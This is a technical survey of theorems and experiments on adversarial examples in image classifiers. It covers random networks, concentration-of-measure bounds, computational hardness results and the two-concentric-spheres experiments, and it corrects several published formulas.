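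For general activations, the length of the network's input x has to stay in proportion to √d. Montanari and Wu give the example of a unit that outputs zero until the unit's own input exceeds 1. If x is much shorter than √d, almost every unit outputs zero and small changes to x have no effect.

### Convolutional networks

The theorems above concern fully connected layers, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional networks have adversarial inputs too. The proof considers the rotated versions of an input x. If the network's output takes each sign on a substantial fraction of them, most of them lie close to one with the opposite sign. The same is then probably true of x itself, because rotating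 the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and the rotated weights are just as likely as the original ones.

If the activation is odd, meaning ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), this argument works for any layers after the first, however wide or deep. For ReLU networks, the depth must be constant. The proof gives no method for finding the adversarial input.

Daniely and Mehalel supply such a method. They prove that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign with probability at least 0.95. If most input values are not close to zero, the step is a fraction of about 1/√N of the input's length, where N is the total number of input values. No theorem of this kind could do much better, because flipping a random linear classifier also takes a change of about that size. Their proof needs a smooth activation, constant depth, and channel numbers that do not grow too much from layer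 to layer. (A channel is one of the values stored at each position, such as the amount of red in a pixel.)

These results apply less directly to real image classifiers than they appear to. In Daniely's theorems, d is the number of channels at each position, not the size of the whole image, and a colour image has only three channels. With so few, his bound on the distance to an adversarial input is larger than the length of the image vector. Daniely and Mehalel require the number of channels to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions, which three channels cannot do once the resolution is high enough.

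### Gradient norms and image size

How much an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change the output depends on the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A random network's gradient has constant ℓ2 length spread over d coordinates, so each entry is about 1/√d and the sum is about √d. In the two-layer ReLU case, shifting every coordinate by about 0.023 brings a typical output to zero when the input has 3,072 coordinates, and a shift of 0.003 is enough when it has 150,528.

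*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) proved that, for many standard architectures at initialization, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input grows as √n, where n is the input dimension, regardless of how the layers connect. The linear account's total, εmn, grows in proportion to n only if the average weight magnitude m stays fixed. Standard initialization shrinks the weights in proportion to 1/√n, so the total grows as √n.

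Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found in experiments that average gradient norms closely track vulnerability. After training, gradient norms on the training set were strikingly different from those on the test set. The researchers suggest that training's effects on the gradient do not generalize well, and that away from the training set a network may revert to gradients like those it had at initialization. This explanation is their interpretation of the measurements, while the √d growth at initialization is a theorem.

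### What training leaves in place

Bartlett and colleagues ask whether trained networks remain nearly linear, as random ones are. Measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that many do not, but small perturbations can still change their classifications. Daniely and Shacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after rescaling each image to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial input within a few units of the original. This was a small test on an easy data set, and it does not show that the mechanism is the same as in random networks.

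In the two-layer network, gradients can keep a random component after training if all the training inputs lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Each training example x changes a weight vector w_ℓ by a multiple of x, so the updates also lie in that subspace, and the part of w_ℓ perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. The simplest case is a pixel that is black (zero) in every training image, because the weights attached to it never change.

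These leftover weights have no effect on the training inputs, so reducing the training loss does not require correcting them, but they still contribute to the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If the subspace covers a small share of the dimensions and many units remain active, the perpendicular part of this gradient stays about as long as it was before training. Training usually makes outputs larger, which protects the network somewhat. If the typical output rises from 0.7 to 7, the required step grows from about 1 to 10. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, that is still less than a fifth of the input's length.

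Melamed and colleagues (2023) studied data on a low-dimensional subspace, and Daniely cites their paper as a proof that trained two-layer networks have adversarial inputs. The mechanism resembles Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, since the network is sensitive in directions in which the data do not vary. Weight decay can reduce this sensitivity by shrinking the initial weights in those directions towards zero, since no training example pushes them back up. Starting with smaller weights also reduces it. Both measures protect only against input changes that leave the subspace.

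### When training picks a fragile solution

Training can also produce a fragile network when a robust one would fit the same data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks.

A linear classifier shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose n training inputs, labeled +1 or −1, have length √d and are all perpendicular to one another. Gradient training from zero weights gives every example equal influence, so the final weight vector is proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Each example is then √(d/n) from the decision boundary, or about 7.5 when d = 3,072 and n = 55. An attacker can cover that distance by shifting an input slightly along the direction of every training example at once, with each shift toward the boundary.

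A rule that assigns each input the label of its nearest training example also labels all the training data correctly, but it is about five times as hard to fool as the previous classifier. The training examples are √(2d) apart, so an attacker has to move an example half that distance, about 39, to change its label. A two-layer network can do about as well if it has one hidden unit for each example that responds only to inputs close to that example.

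In cases like this the weakness comes from the kind of solution that training finds, since the data permit a robust classifier. According to Montanari and Wu, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues assumes that training reaches a network that classifies the whole training set correctly, and it covers training sets of at most √d examples. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that is 55 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore proves that training can favour non-robust networks, but not that this bias explains the adversarial inputs of large image classifiers.

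A theorem about most random weights may not hold for the weights that training finds, and different training can lead to different weights. Bubeck and colleagues point out that iterated attacks still fool networks trained on single-step attacks, and that training on iterated attacks gives better robustness. To cover every possible classifier, a theorem has to make assumptions about the inputs rather than the weights.

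## Theorems that apply to any classifier

Most theorems that cover every classifier use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved such theorems for inputs on a sphere and for inputs in a cube.

### The sphere theorem

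The inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the classifier gives every point on the sphere one label. The theorem applies to any class c whose label covers at most half the sphere, which excludes at most one class. An input from class c is safe if the classifier gives the label c to it and to every point within distance ε of it, and the proof shows that safe inputs are rare.

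1. The points with any label other than c cover at least half the sphere.
2. The ε-expansion of this set is the set together with every point within ε of it. By an isoperimetric inequality that goes back to Paul Lévy, no set covering half the sphere or more has a smaller ε-expansion than a half sphere does.
3. The ε-expansion of a half sphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
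4. A safe point lies outside the expansion, so safe points cover at most √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
5. Inputs from class c might fall in the safe region more often than its area suggests. Let V be the highest density of class c relative to a uniform spread. The probability that a random input from class c is safe is then at most V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The proof measures distance along the surface. The straight-line distance is slightly shorter, so the result also holds for ℓ2 budgets.

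For n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, the exponent is about −15.4 and the safe share is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or one input in 7.4 million. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart, so a perturbation of 0.1 is about 7% of that distance. With 150,528 dimensions, a budget of 0.014 gives the same bound.

In the extreme case V = 1, class c covers the whole sphere evenly, so the classifier gets at least half of that class's inputs wrong without any attack. If ten classes divide the sphere equally and each spreads evenly over its part, V is 10 and the safe share is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

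The theorem gives no guarantee at this budget once V exceeds 7.4 million, which happens if the class occupies less than one part in 7.4 million of the surface. Such a class can still be almost as wide as a hemisphere, because in 3,072 dimensions a cap of about this area stretches from the north pole to about 5 degrees above the equator. If a classifier assigns the whole northern hemisphere to a class that lies within this cap, all of the class's inputs are at least 0.09 from the decision boundary.

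Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, so their theorem applies even to a perfect classifier. But if the true classes are the northern and southern hemispheres of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every input is within 0.1 of the other class, and a perfect classifier should change its label when a perturbation moves the input across the equator. The theorem then reflects how close the classes are rather than a fault in the classifier.

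### The cube theorem

Images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, and no single shape is known to expand least in a cube. Shafahi and colleagues therefore derive the result from the normal distribution, where half-spaces expand least.

Take n independent standard normal values and replace each with its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The result is a uniformly random point of the cube. The percentile curve Φ is never steeper than 1/√(2π), so a step of length √(2π)·ε between normal points becomes a step of at most ε in the cube. A set that fills half the cube therefore has an ε-expansion that fills at least Φ(√(2π)·ε). The part of a normal distribution above x is less than e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)). Substituting x = √(2π)·ε gives

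probability that an input is safe ≤ U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class and plays the role of V.

The published theorem has e^(−2πε²), but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that the proof gives e^(−πε²), as does the derivation above. The error seems to come from the end of the appendix, which uses a formula for the integral of e^(−t²), although the normal density contains e^(−t²/2).

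A counterexample shows that the published form is false, not just unproved. Suppose a plane divides the 3,072-dimensional cube in two according to whether a point's coordinates sum to more than 1,536. The signed distance of a random point from the plane is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29. About 2.1 × 10⁻¹² of the cube lies more than 2 units from the plane on a given side. The published formula gives an upper bound of 9.7 × 10⁻¹³ for this fraction, which is too low, while the corrected formula gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

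With the correction, the guarantee is weaker at realistic budgets but still strong. For a class with U = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 (8/255 in each of 3,072 coordinates), at most 7 inputs in a million are safe under the corrected formula, compared with 5 in ten billion under the published one.

The guarantee depends heavily on U, however. Suppose the inputs of one class are spread evenly over the part of the cube where every coordinate is between 0 and 0.9. The class then fills 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10. If the attacker's mean squared change per coordinate stays fixed as n grows, the factor e^(−πε²) shrinks exponentially with n, so the guarantee holds for large n only if U grows more slowly than this factor shrinks.

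#### Budgets per coordinate

The cube theorem is weak for ℓ∞ budgets. The same formula holds with ε as the largest change to any coordinate, but for ε = 8/255 its upper limit on the probability that an input is safe is about 5, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The sharper expression Φ(√(2π)·ε) limits the safe part of the cube to 47%, barely below the 50% that the class's label could cover. It gives a slightly stronger limit when a label covers a small part of the cube. If a class spreads evenly over one-thousandth of the cube and the classifier gives it exactly that region, at least 23% of the class's inputs are vulnerable.

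A better proof could not remove this weakness. Suppose a classifier looks at only one pixel and outputs one label if that pixel is brighter than mid-grey and another if it is darker. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can fool it only when that pixel is already within 0.031 of mid-grey, which is true of 6.3% of uniformly random images at any resolution. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 can fool it on every image by changing only that pixel. The ℓ2 guarantee covers such large changes to a single pixel, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids them.

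Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for attackers who change a few coordinates by any amount. If an attacker can change k coordinates, at most 2U · e^(−k²/n) of the class is safe. With U = 1 and n = 3,072, changing 128 coordinates leaves at most 1% of the class safe.

### Starting from existing errors

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the error-region definition, so it assumes that the classifier already makes some mistakes. Its theorem covers normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces of growing dimension n in which concentration is strong. In these spaces, if a set has at least half the probability, the points farther than b from it have total probability at most k₁ · e^(−k₂b²n), where k₁ and k₂ are constants. For the unit sphere, k₁ is about 0.63 and k₂ about ½.

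The proof expands the error set twice. Suppose the error set has probability p, and choose b₁ so that k₁ · e^(−k₂b₁²n) is just below p. If the b₁-expansion of the error set covered less than half the space, the points outside it would cover more than half. Expanding those points by b₁ would then cover more than 1 − p and so run into the error set, which contradicts the fact that they are all farther than b₁ from it. The first expansion therefore covers at least half the space. A second expansion, by b₂, covers all but a share q. The total budget is

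b₁ + b₂ = √(ln(k₁/p) / (k₂n)) + √(ln(k₁/q) / (k₂n)).

High accuracy gives little protection against adversarial inputs. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier with a 1% error rate has an error within a distance of 0.104 of at least 99% of inputs. Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, increases that distance by only about 40%, to 0.145.

Normal Lévy families include the cube, the rotations that Daniely used for convolutional networks, and the orderings of a list. Earlier results for normal distributions, strings of bits and spheres follow as special cases, including a bound by Gilmer and colleagues for two concentric spheres. Direct proofs of these results give better constants.

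Another family of inputs has independent coordinates, with distance measured as the number of coordinates that differ. If a classifier errs on 1% of such inputs, changing 169 of 3,072 coordinates is enough to reach an error from 99% of them. With 150,528 coordinates it takes about 1,180 changes, so the share of coordinates falls from 5.5% to 0.8%. Each coordinate can follow any distribution, but the coordinates must be independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent.

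#### Transport inequalities

Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses transport inequalities, which limit how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another, given their relative entropy (a measure of how different they are). For adversarial inputs, the first distribution is the inputs, and the second is the same inputs restricted to those the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate is p, the relative entropy is ln(1/p). For standard normal inputs, the average distance moved is then at most √(2 ln(1/p)), and the average distance from an input to the nearest error is no larger. For p = 1% the limit is 3.03 in any number of dimensions, while a typical input with 3,072 coordinates has length 55.

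This argument applies to any distribution that satisfies a transport inequality with a small enough constant, even without independence or uniform density. A distribution made of well-separated clumps does not satisfy the inequality with a constant that small.

### Images from a smooth generator

Real images do not fill a cube evenly. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead assume that a generator g produces each image from a latent vector z of d independent standard normal values, as image-generating networks do. They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that a small change to z makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, the image moves at most L times as far as z does.

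A classifier of images also divides up the latent vectors, because each one produces an image with some label. The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions puts most latent vectors close to one with a different label, and smoothness puts the two images close together. If no label covers more than half the images, at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

of them lie within η of an image with another label. For η = 2L, this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2 is then about 20% of an image's length when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000.

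The formula includes the number of latent dimensions but not the number of pixels. Raising the resolution of the same pictures therefore strengthens the guarantee only if it also adds latent dimensions or makes the generator smoother relative to the size of the images. The altered image also comes from the generator, so it is a picture that the data could contain.

The guaranteed distance to a different label shrinks as the number of classes grows. With two equally common labels, half the latent vectors lie within 0.67 of a different label. With ten labels the distance is 0.36, and with 1,000 it is 0.20. These values are exact when a flat boundary in latent space separates each class from the rest, which is the most robust arrangement. A classifier that splits its classes into many pieces is much less robust. If two classes alternate like the squares of a checkerboard in 100 latent dimensions,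 at least 63% of vectors lie within 0.01 of the other class, compared with 0.8% for a single flat boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that the same adversarial change can fool two classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, the guaranteed probability that one change alters both predictions is 2δ lower than the guaranteed probability for a single classifier. This gives a reason for transfer that does not depend on linearity or similar weights. It does not predict that both classifiers will choose the same wrong label, although Goodfellow and colleagues found that they often do.

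#### The guarantee and measured robustness

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with real networks by training a generator with 100 latent values on CIFAR-10. They calculated that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of images could be given a different label by a change of no more than 10% of the typical image length. For an ordinary wide residual network, a change of 0.02% of that length was enough for a quarter of images. Training on attacked images raised this distance to 0.2%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 3.9% to 16%.

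The ordinary network is thus about 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires, and the robust one about 50 times. Part of the gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness. When Fawzi and colleagues measured changes to the latent vector, where smoothness doesn't matter, the limit was only four to six times the measured values. They did not show that a classifier can reach the limit on images. But the theorem accounts for only a small part of the fragility they measured, and it does not rule out much more robust networks.

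### Forcing a chosen label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, and the region with that label may be much smaller than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to this case. They assume that every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, however large n becomes.

Their proof also expands a region twice. The first expansion, by √(ln(1/V₀)/π), makes the target label's region cover at least half the cube. The second, by ε, leaves out at most e^(−πε²) of the cube. Targeting a label therefore adds a distance that does not depend on n. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount can move an input a total distance that grows as √n, so the added distance becomes negligible as n grows.

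The table applies this formula to labels that each cover an equal share of the cube. The attacker's untargeted budget is the length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255. The last two columns give the factor by which the mean squared error grows when the attacker must reach a chosen label.

| Number of labels | Extra ℓ2 length | Factor with 3,072 coordinates | Factor with 150,528 coordinates |
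|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.48 | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.10 | 4.9 | 1.37 |

Having many labels weakens the result only slightly, because V₀ enters the formula only through its logarithm. This effect vanishes as n grows unless the number of labels grows exponentially with n, which could happen if each label were a sequence whose length grew with the input.

Unequal regions are a more serious problem, because an accurate classifier can give some labels very small regions. If a class fills 0.9ⁿ of the cube, a classifier can label it perfectly with a region of that size and give the rest of the cube to other labels. The extra length in the formula is then about 10 for 3,072 coordinates, nearly six times the untargeted budget, and it grows as √n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the average share of m labels is 1/m, and that an accurate classifier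 has to give every class a substantial region. But the average does not limit the smallest share, and they also found that image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the cube as resolution rises, so accuracy alone does not justify their assumption.

### Finding the nearby point

The proofs of these theorems don't show how to find the nearby point. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm for finding it when the input's coordinates are independent. The algorithm requires only a way to draw random coordinates and a test of whether a given input is in the error set, so it doesn't need gradients.

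The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the chance of ending in the error set if the coordinates already settled stay as they are and the rest are drawn at random. It changes the current coordinate to the best available value if that value would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, or if the coordinate's present value would divide the chance by at least e^λ. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone. Raising the threshold λ makes both conditions harder to meet.

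With exact estimates, this procedure always ends in the error set. The chance starts at the error rate p and finishes at 1, so its logarithm rises by ln(1/p) in total. Each change raises the logarithm by at least λ, and each unchanged coordinate lowers it by at most λ²/2 on average. The expected number of changes is therefore at most ln(1/p)/λ + nλ/2. Choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2n ln(1/p)), or about 168 changes for 3,072 coordinates and a 1% error rate.

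In practice the algorithm has to estimate the chances by sampling, which takes many samples when the chances are very small. Etesami and colleagues therefore stop the search if the chance falls too low, and prove that this rarely happens. The running time grows as a power of n, 1/p and one over the permitted failure rate. An earlier algorithm by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody scored each change by the amount it added to the chance instead of the factor by which it multiplied the chance. It worked only for error rates well above 1/√n, which is about 1.8% for 3,072 coordinates.

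Simpler searches can fail even when a nearby error is certain to exist. Suppose the inputs are random strings of n bits and the errors are the strings with fewer 1s than average. Flipping on the order of √n well-chosen bits reaches an error, but random flips mostly cancel out. Etesami and colleagues use randomly chosen half-spaces as error sets to prove that a search needs exponentially many queries if it fixes them all in advance or tests only points within the budget. Their algorithm avoids this by testing points far from the original input, although it ends at a point close by.

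These requirements limit what we can conclude about images from the algorithm. Redrawing each pixel of a photograph independently of the others produces static, and the attacker would need to know the true label of that static. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

Training sets fit the assumptions better, because training examples are usually independent draws. A set of m examples is a point with m coordinates, and the "error set" can be all the training sets that lead to a particular failure. If 1% of training sets of 50,000 examples would produce the failure, the same formula gives about 680 replaced examples on average. The replacements can all have correct labels. However, the attacker would have to run the training algorithm many times to estimate the chances of failure.

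#### Problems that are hard for the attacker

For other distributions, finding the nearby error may take more computation than an attacker has. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) starts with any problem for which a classifier has a low error rate but many adversarial inputs, where the size of a change is the number of coordinates changed. It then constructs a related problem and classifier that have about as many adversarial inputs, but against which an attacker with limited computing power succeeds no more often than the original error rate. The paper also proves a converse, that this kind of protection requires computationally hard problems to exist.

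This is compatible with the efficient attack of Etesami and colleagues, which relies on independent coordinates and a test for errors. In the constructed problem, the attacker presumably lacks at least one of these. The problem shows that a realistic attacker may fail even when the existence theorems guarantee that adversarial inputs exist.

#### Problems that are hard for the defender

Computation can also stand in the way of the person training the model. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, construct a two-class problem that a simple linear classifier can learn accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and relatively few training examples contain enough information to identify it. But no efficient algorithm can learn it if the algorithm sees the data only through approximate averages, even when the attacker's budget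 is small. (Researchers call this the statistical query model.)

A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removed the restriction to averages. It constructed a classification problem for which some classifier withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves. It then proved that learning a robust classifier for this problem is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

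Both problems are artificial, and neither paper shows that recognizing images is hard in this way. The papers do show that repeated failure to train a robust model is weak evidence that no robust model exists. This explanation differs from the geometric one because there can be a classifier for which every input is far from an error, even if nobody can find it.

### What the inevitability claims assume

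The theorems differ in what they require of the inputs and the classifier.

| Result | Inputs | Classifier | A successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Sphere or cube, with limited peak density | Gives the class's label to at most half the space | Produces a label other than the input's class |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any space with strong concentration | Already makes some errors | Produces a real error |
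| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with many normal latent values | Gives no label to more than half the images | Changes the prediction |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Cube, with limited peak density | Gives every label a fixed share of the cube | Produces a chosen label |

The result in every row also depends on how distance is measured, as the one-pixel classifier shows for ℓ∞ budgets. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability ill-posed because the answer changes with the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

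The sphere and cube theorems also assume that the classifier labels every point of the space, including static. A classifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" can confine its ordinary labels to small regions around the data, so an attacker may be unable to move an input from one class to another within the budget. The attacker could still push inputs into "don't know", which would make the classifier less useful but would not produce a wrong label.

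The assumption about spread is the hardest to repair. If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, their density is infinite and the cube theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and then attacking the noisy images. But the density can still be too high for the theorem to be useful. In the extreme case of a class with a single image, noise of up to 8/255 in either direction gives a density of about 10³⁶⁹⁴ in 3,072 dimensions. The theorem then gives no guarantee for budgets below about 52, which is almost the length of the cube's diagonal.

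Human vision offers a check on the theorems that cover perfect classifiers. A person who sorts images into classes is also a classifier, so if images met the theorems' assumptions, small changes would alter people's answers on most images too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that if people withstand small changes, no smooth generator with very many latent dimensions can describe natural images. The argument does not apply to the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues when human judgement defines the true labels, because that theorem's expansion starts from a classifier's errors, and people then make none.

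## Experiments on two concentric spheres

The concentration theorems apply most directly to inputs spread evenly over a simple shape, and photographs are not spread this way. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed a task with evenly spread inputs so that they could compare trained networks with the theory.

### The task and the attack

Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the model has to predict which sphere it came from. One sphere has radius 1 and the other 1.3, and most of the experiments use 500 dimensions. Checking whether a point's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 classifies every input correctly.

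The attack is projected gradient descent, except that after each step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. The search therefore never leaves the sphere it started on, so the true label cannot change, and the altered point is exactly as likely to occur in the data as the original. If the model labels the original correctly, the three definitions of an adversarial input agree.

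Gilmer and colleagues stopped the attack at the first misclassified point to estimate the distance to the nearest error. To find the worst errors, they let the search continue until it stopped improving, however far it had travelled.

### Errors that random sampling missed

In the main run, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units trained on 50 million freshly drawn random points. It then made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere, so with 95% confidence its error rate on either sphere is below about 3 in 10 million.

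The attack still found errors on the spheres, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The closest pair among 10,000 random points was much farther apart, at 1.25.

Two-dimensional slices through the space show why sampling missed these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to a circle of radius 1.15. When one direction pointed towards a worst-case error, the boundary was badly distorted, and the network confidently assigned some points at distances greater than 2 from the centre to the inner sphere. In a slice along two such directions, it misclassified the entire outer circle. Random points almost never have a large component in these directions.

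The attack can succeed with a smaller change if it is allowed to leave the sphere. For points on the inner sphere, the nearest point in the gap that the network assigned to the outer sphere was 0.08 away on average, about half the distance to the perfect boundary. But the errors on the spheres show that adversarial inputs can also lie within the region that the data occupy, contrary to what several explanations had assumed.

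With fewer dimensions, the errors were farther away or the attack could not find them. At 100 dimensions, the mean distance to the nearest error levelled off near 0.7. Below 100, the attack found no errors, although an earlier version of the paper gave this limit as around 60. In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors on either circle after training on 100 points. For the dimensions in between, the only evidence that the network made no errors is that a gradient search failed to find any.

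### The bound on distance to an error

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any model, the error rate puts an upper limit on the mean distance to the nearest error. Let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that the model misclassifies, and let n be the number of dimensions.

1. By the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, a cap has the smallest ε-expansion of any error set of its size. It therefore leaves the most points farther than ε from an error. This holds for every ε, so a cap also gives the largest possible mean distance.
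2. Put the cap at the north pole, so that it contains all points above some height h. The height of a random point is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For the cap to cover a share μ of the sphere, h must be about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.
3. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, where a short distance towards the pole is almost equal to the gain in height. The distance from a point to the cap is therefore about h minus the point's own height. Heights average zero, so the mean distance is about h.

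The limit is therefore

mean distance to an error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n, approximately.

For n = 500 and μ = 0.01, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The paper's appendix includes an extra factor of √2, which would give 0.15, but the curve that Gilmer and colleagues plotted omits it, as does the calculation above.

In 500 dimensions, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of about 6,000. The number of dimensions matters more. At a 1% error rate, the limit is 0.23 in 100 dimensions and 0.04 in 3,072.

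The bound also helps explain the results at lower dimensions. A mean distance of 0.7 in 100 dimensions is possible only if the error rate is below one in a trillion. The network at 100 dimensions was therefore far more accurate than anyone could verify by sampling, which is partly why its errors were farther away.

### How closely trained networks follow the bound

The bound is only an upper limit, and a network whose errors were scattered over the sphere in many small patches would be much more fragile.

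Gilmer and colleagues trained three network designs in 500 dimensions: the small ReLU network, an eight-layer ReLU network with over 29 million parameters, and a simpler "quadratic" network. They trained each design on five amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from 100,000 random points and the mean distance to an error by running the attack from 100 random points.

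All three designs stayed close to the bound, so on this task the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed. Some networks appeared slightly better than the bound allows because both estimates are noisy and a gradient search may miss the nearest error. By contrast, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Fawzi and colleagues tested was far less robust than their theorem allows.

The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, including the one in the main run, because 100,000 samples cannot measure an error rate far below one in 100,000. If the main network misclassified 3 in 10 million points, about the most its test results allow, the best possible mean distance to an error would be 0.22. A lower error rate would make that distance larger. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18, so this network was somewhat more fragile than its accuracy required.

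### How wrong coefficients give right answers

The quadratic network is simple enough that its errors can be read from its weights. It has one hidden layer, in which each unit squares its input, and it adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by a constant and adds another constant. After a suitable rotation of the input x into z, Gilmer and colleagues could write the output as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² − 1.

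The network assigns a point to the outer sphere if this value is positive. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid that extends 1/√αᵢ from the centre along axis i. To separate the spheres perfectly, the ellipsoid must fit between them, so every coefficient must lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If a coefficient exceeds 1, the ellipsoid cuts inside the inner sphere along that axis, and the network misclassifies the inner-sphere points there. If a coefficient is below 0.59, the ellipsoid extends beyond the outer sphere, and the network misclassifies the outer-sphere points there.

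After training on a fixed set of a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong. The published numbers are inconsistent. The latest version of the paper gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in the main text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. An earlier version gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹ for the million-point run, but its caption for the matching figure lists 100,000 training points. The 394 and 10⁻¹¹ may come from an older or smaller run.

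Errors in the coefficients can average out. On the inner sphere, the squares zᵢ² add up to 1 and each averages 1/n, so for a random point their weighted sum is close to the average of the coefficients. If that average is near 0.8, almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary, even when few of the coefficients are between 0.59 and 1.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the first 250 of the 500 coefficients are 0.3 and the other 250 are 1.3, so that all of them are wrong. For a point on the inner sphere, the weighted sum is 0.3 + B, where B is the share of the point's squared length that falls in the second half of the coordinates. The network misclassifies the point only if B exceeds 0.7. For random points, B is nearly always close to 0.5, and only about 2 in 100 billion reach 0.7. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical point a distance of about 0.21, which shifts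 enough of its squared length from the first half to the second.

The same example is a reason for caution about the very small error rates in the paper. Gilmer and colleagues estimated them with a normal approximation and noted that its accuracy in the extreme tail was unclear. For this example, their formula gives an error rate of about 2 in a billion, which is 100 times too high.

A network can also be very accurate while ignoring much of its input. In 3,000 dimensions, a rule that uses only half the coordinates can reach an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units in 2,000 dimensions. A network of this kind needs at least 2,000 hidden units to separate the spheres perfectly, because with fewer, some coefficients have to be zero. But the estimated error rates of the trained network were only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹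 on the outer one. The network needed for very low error may therefore be much smaller than the one needed for zero error.

### Ignored coordinates and unchanged predictions

A classifier that ignores part of its input can fail in a way that the attack on the spheres cannot reveal. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that measures a point's length from 490 of its 500 coordinates. Its accuracy on random points was nearly 100%. An attacker can fool it on any outer point by shrinking the measured coordinates and enlarging the ten ignored ones so that the point stays on the outer sphere. If the classifier's threshold is halfway between the two classes' typical measured lengths, the attacker has to move the point a distance of about 0.47.

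No such attack works on the inner sphere, because the measured length of a point there can never exceed 1. But an attacker can move an inner point outward along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier will still place it on the inner one. Since the true label has changed but the prediction has not, this counts as an error under the error-region definition but not under the changed-prediction definition.

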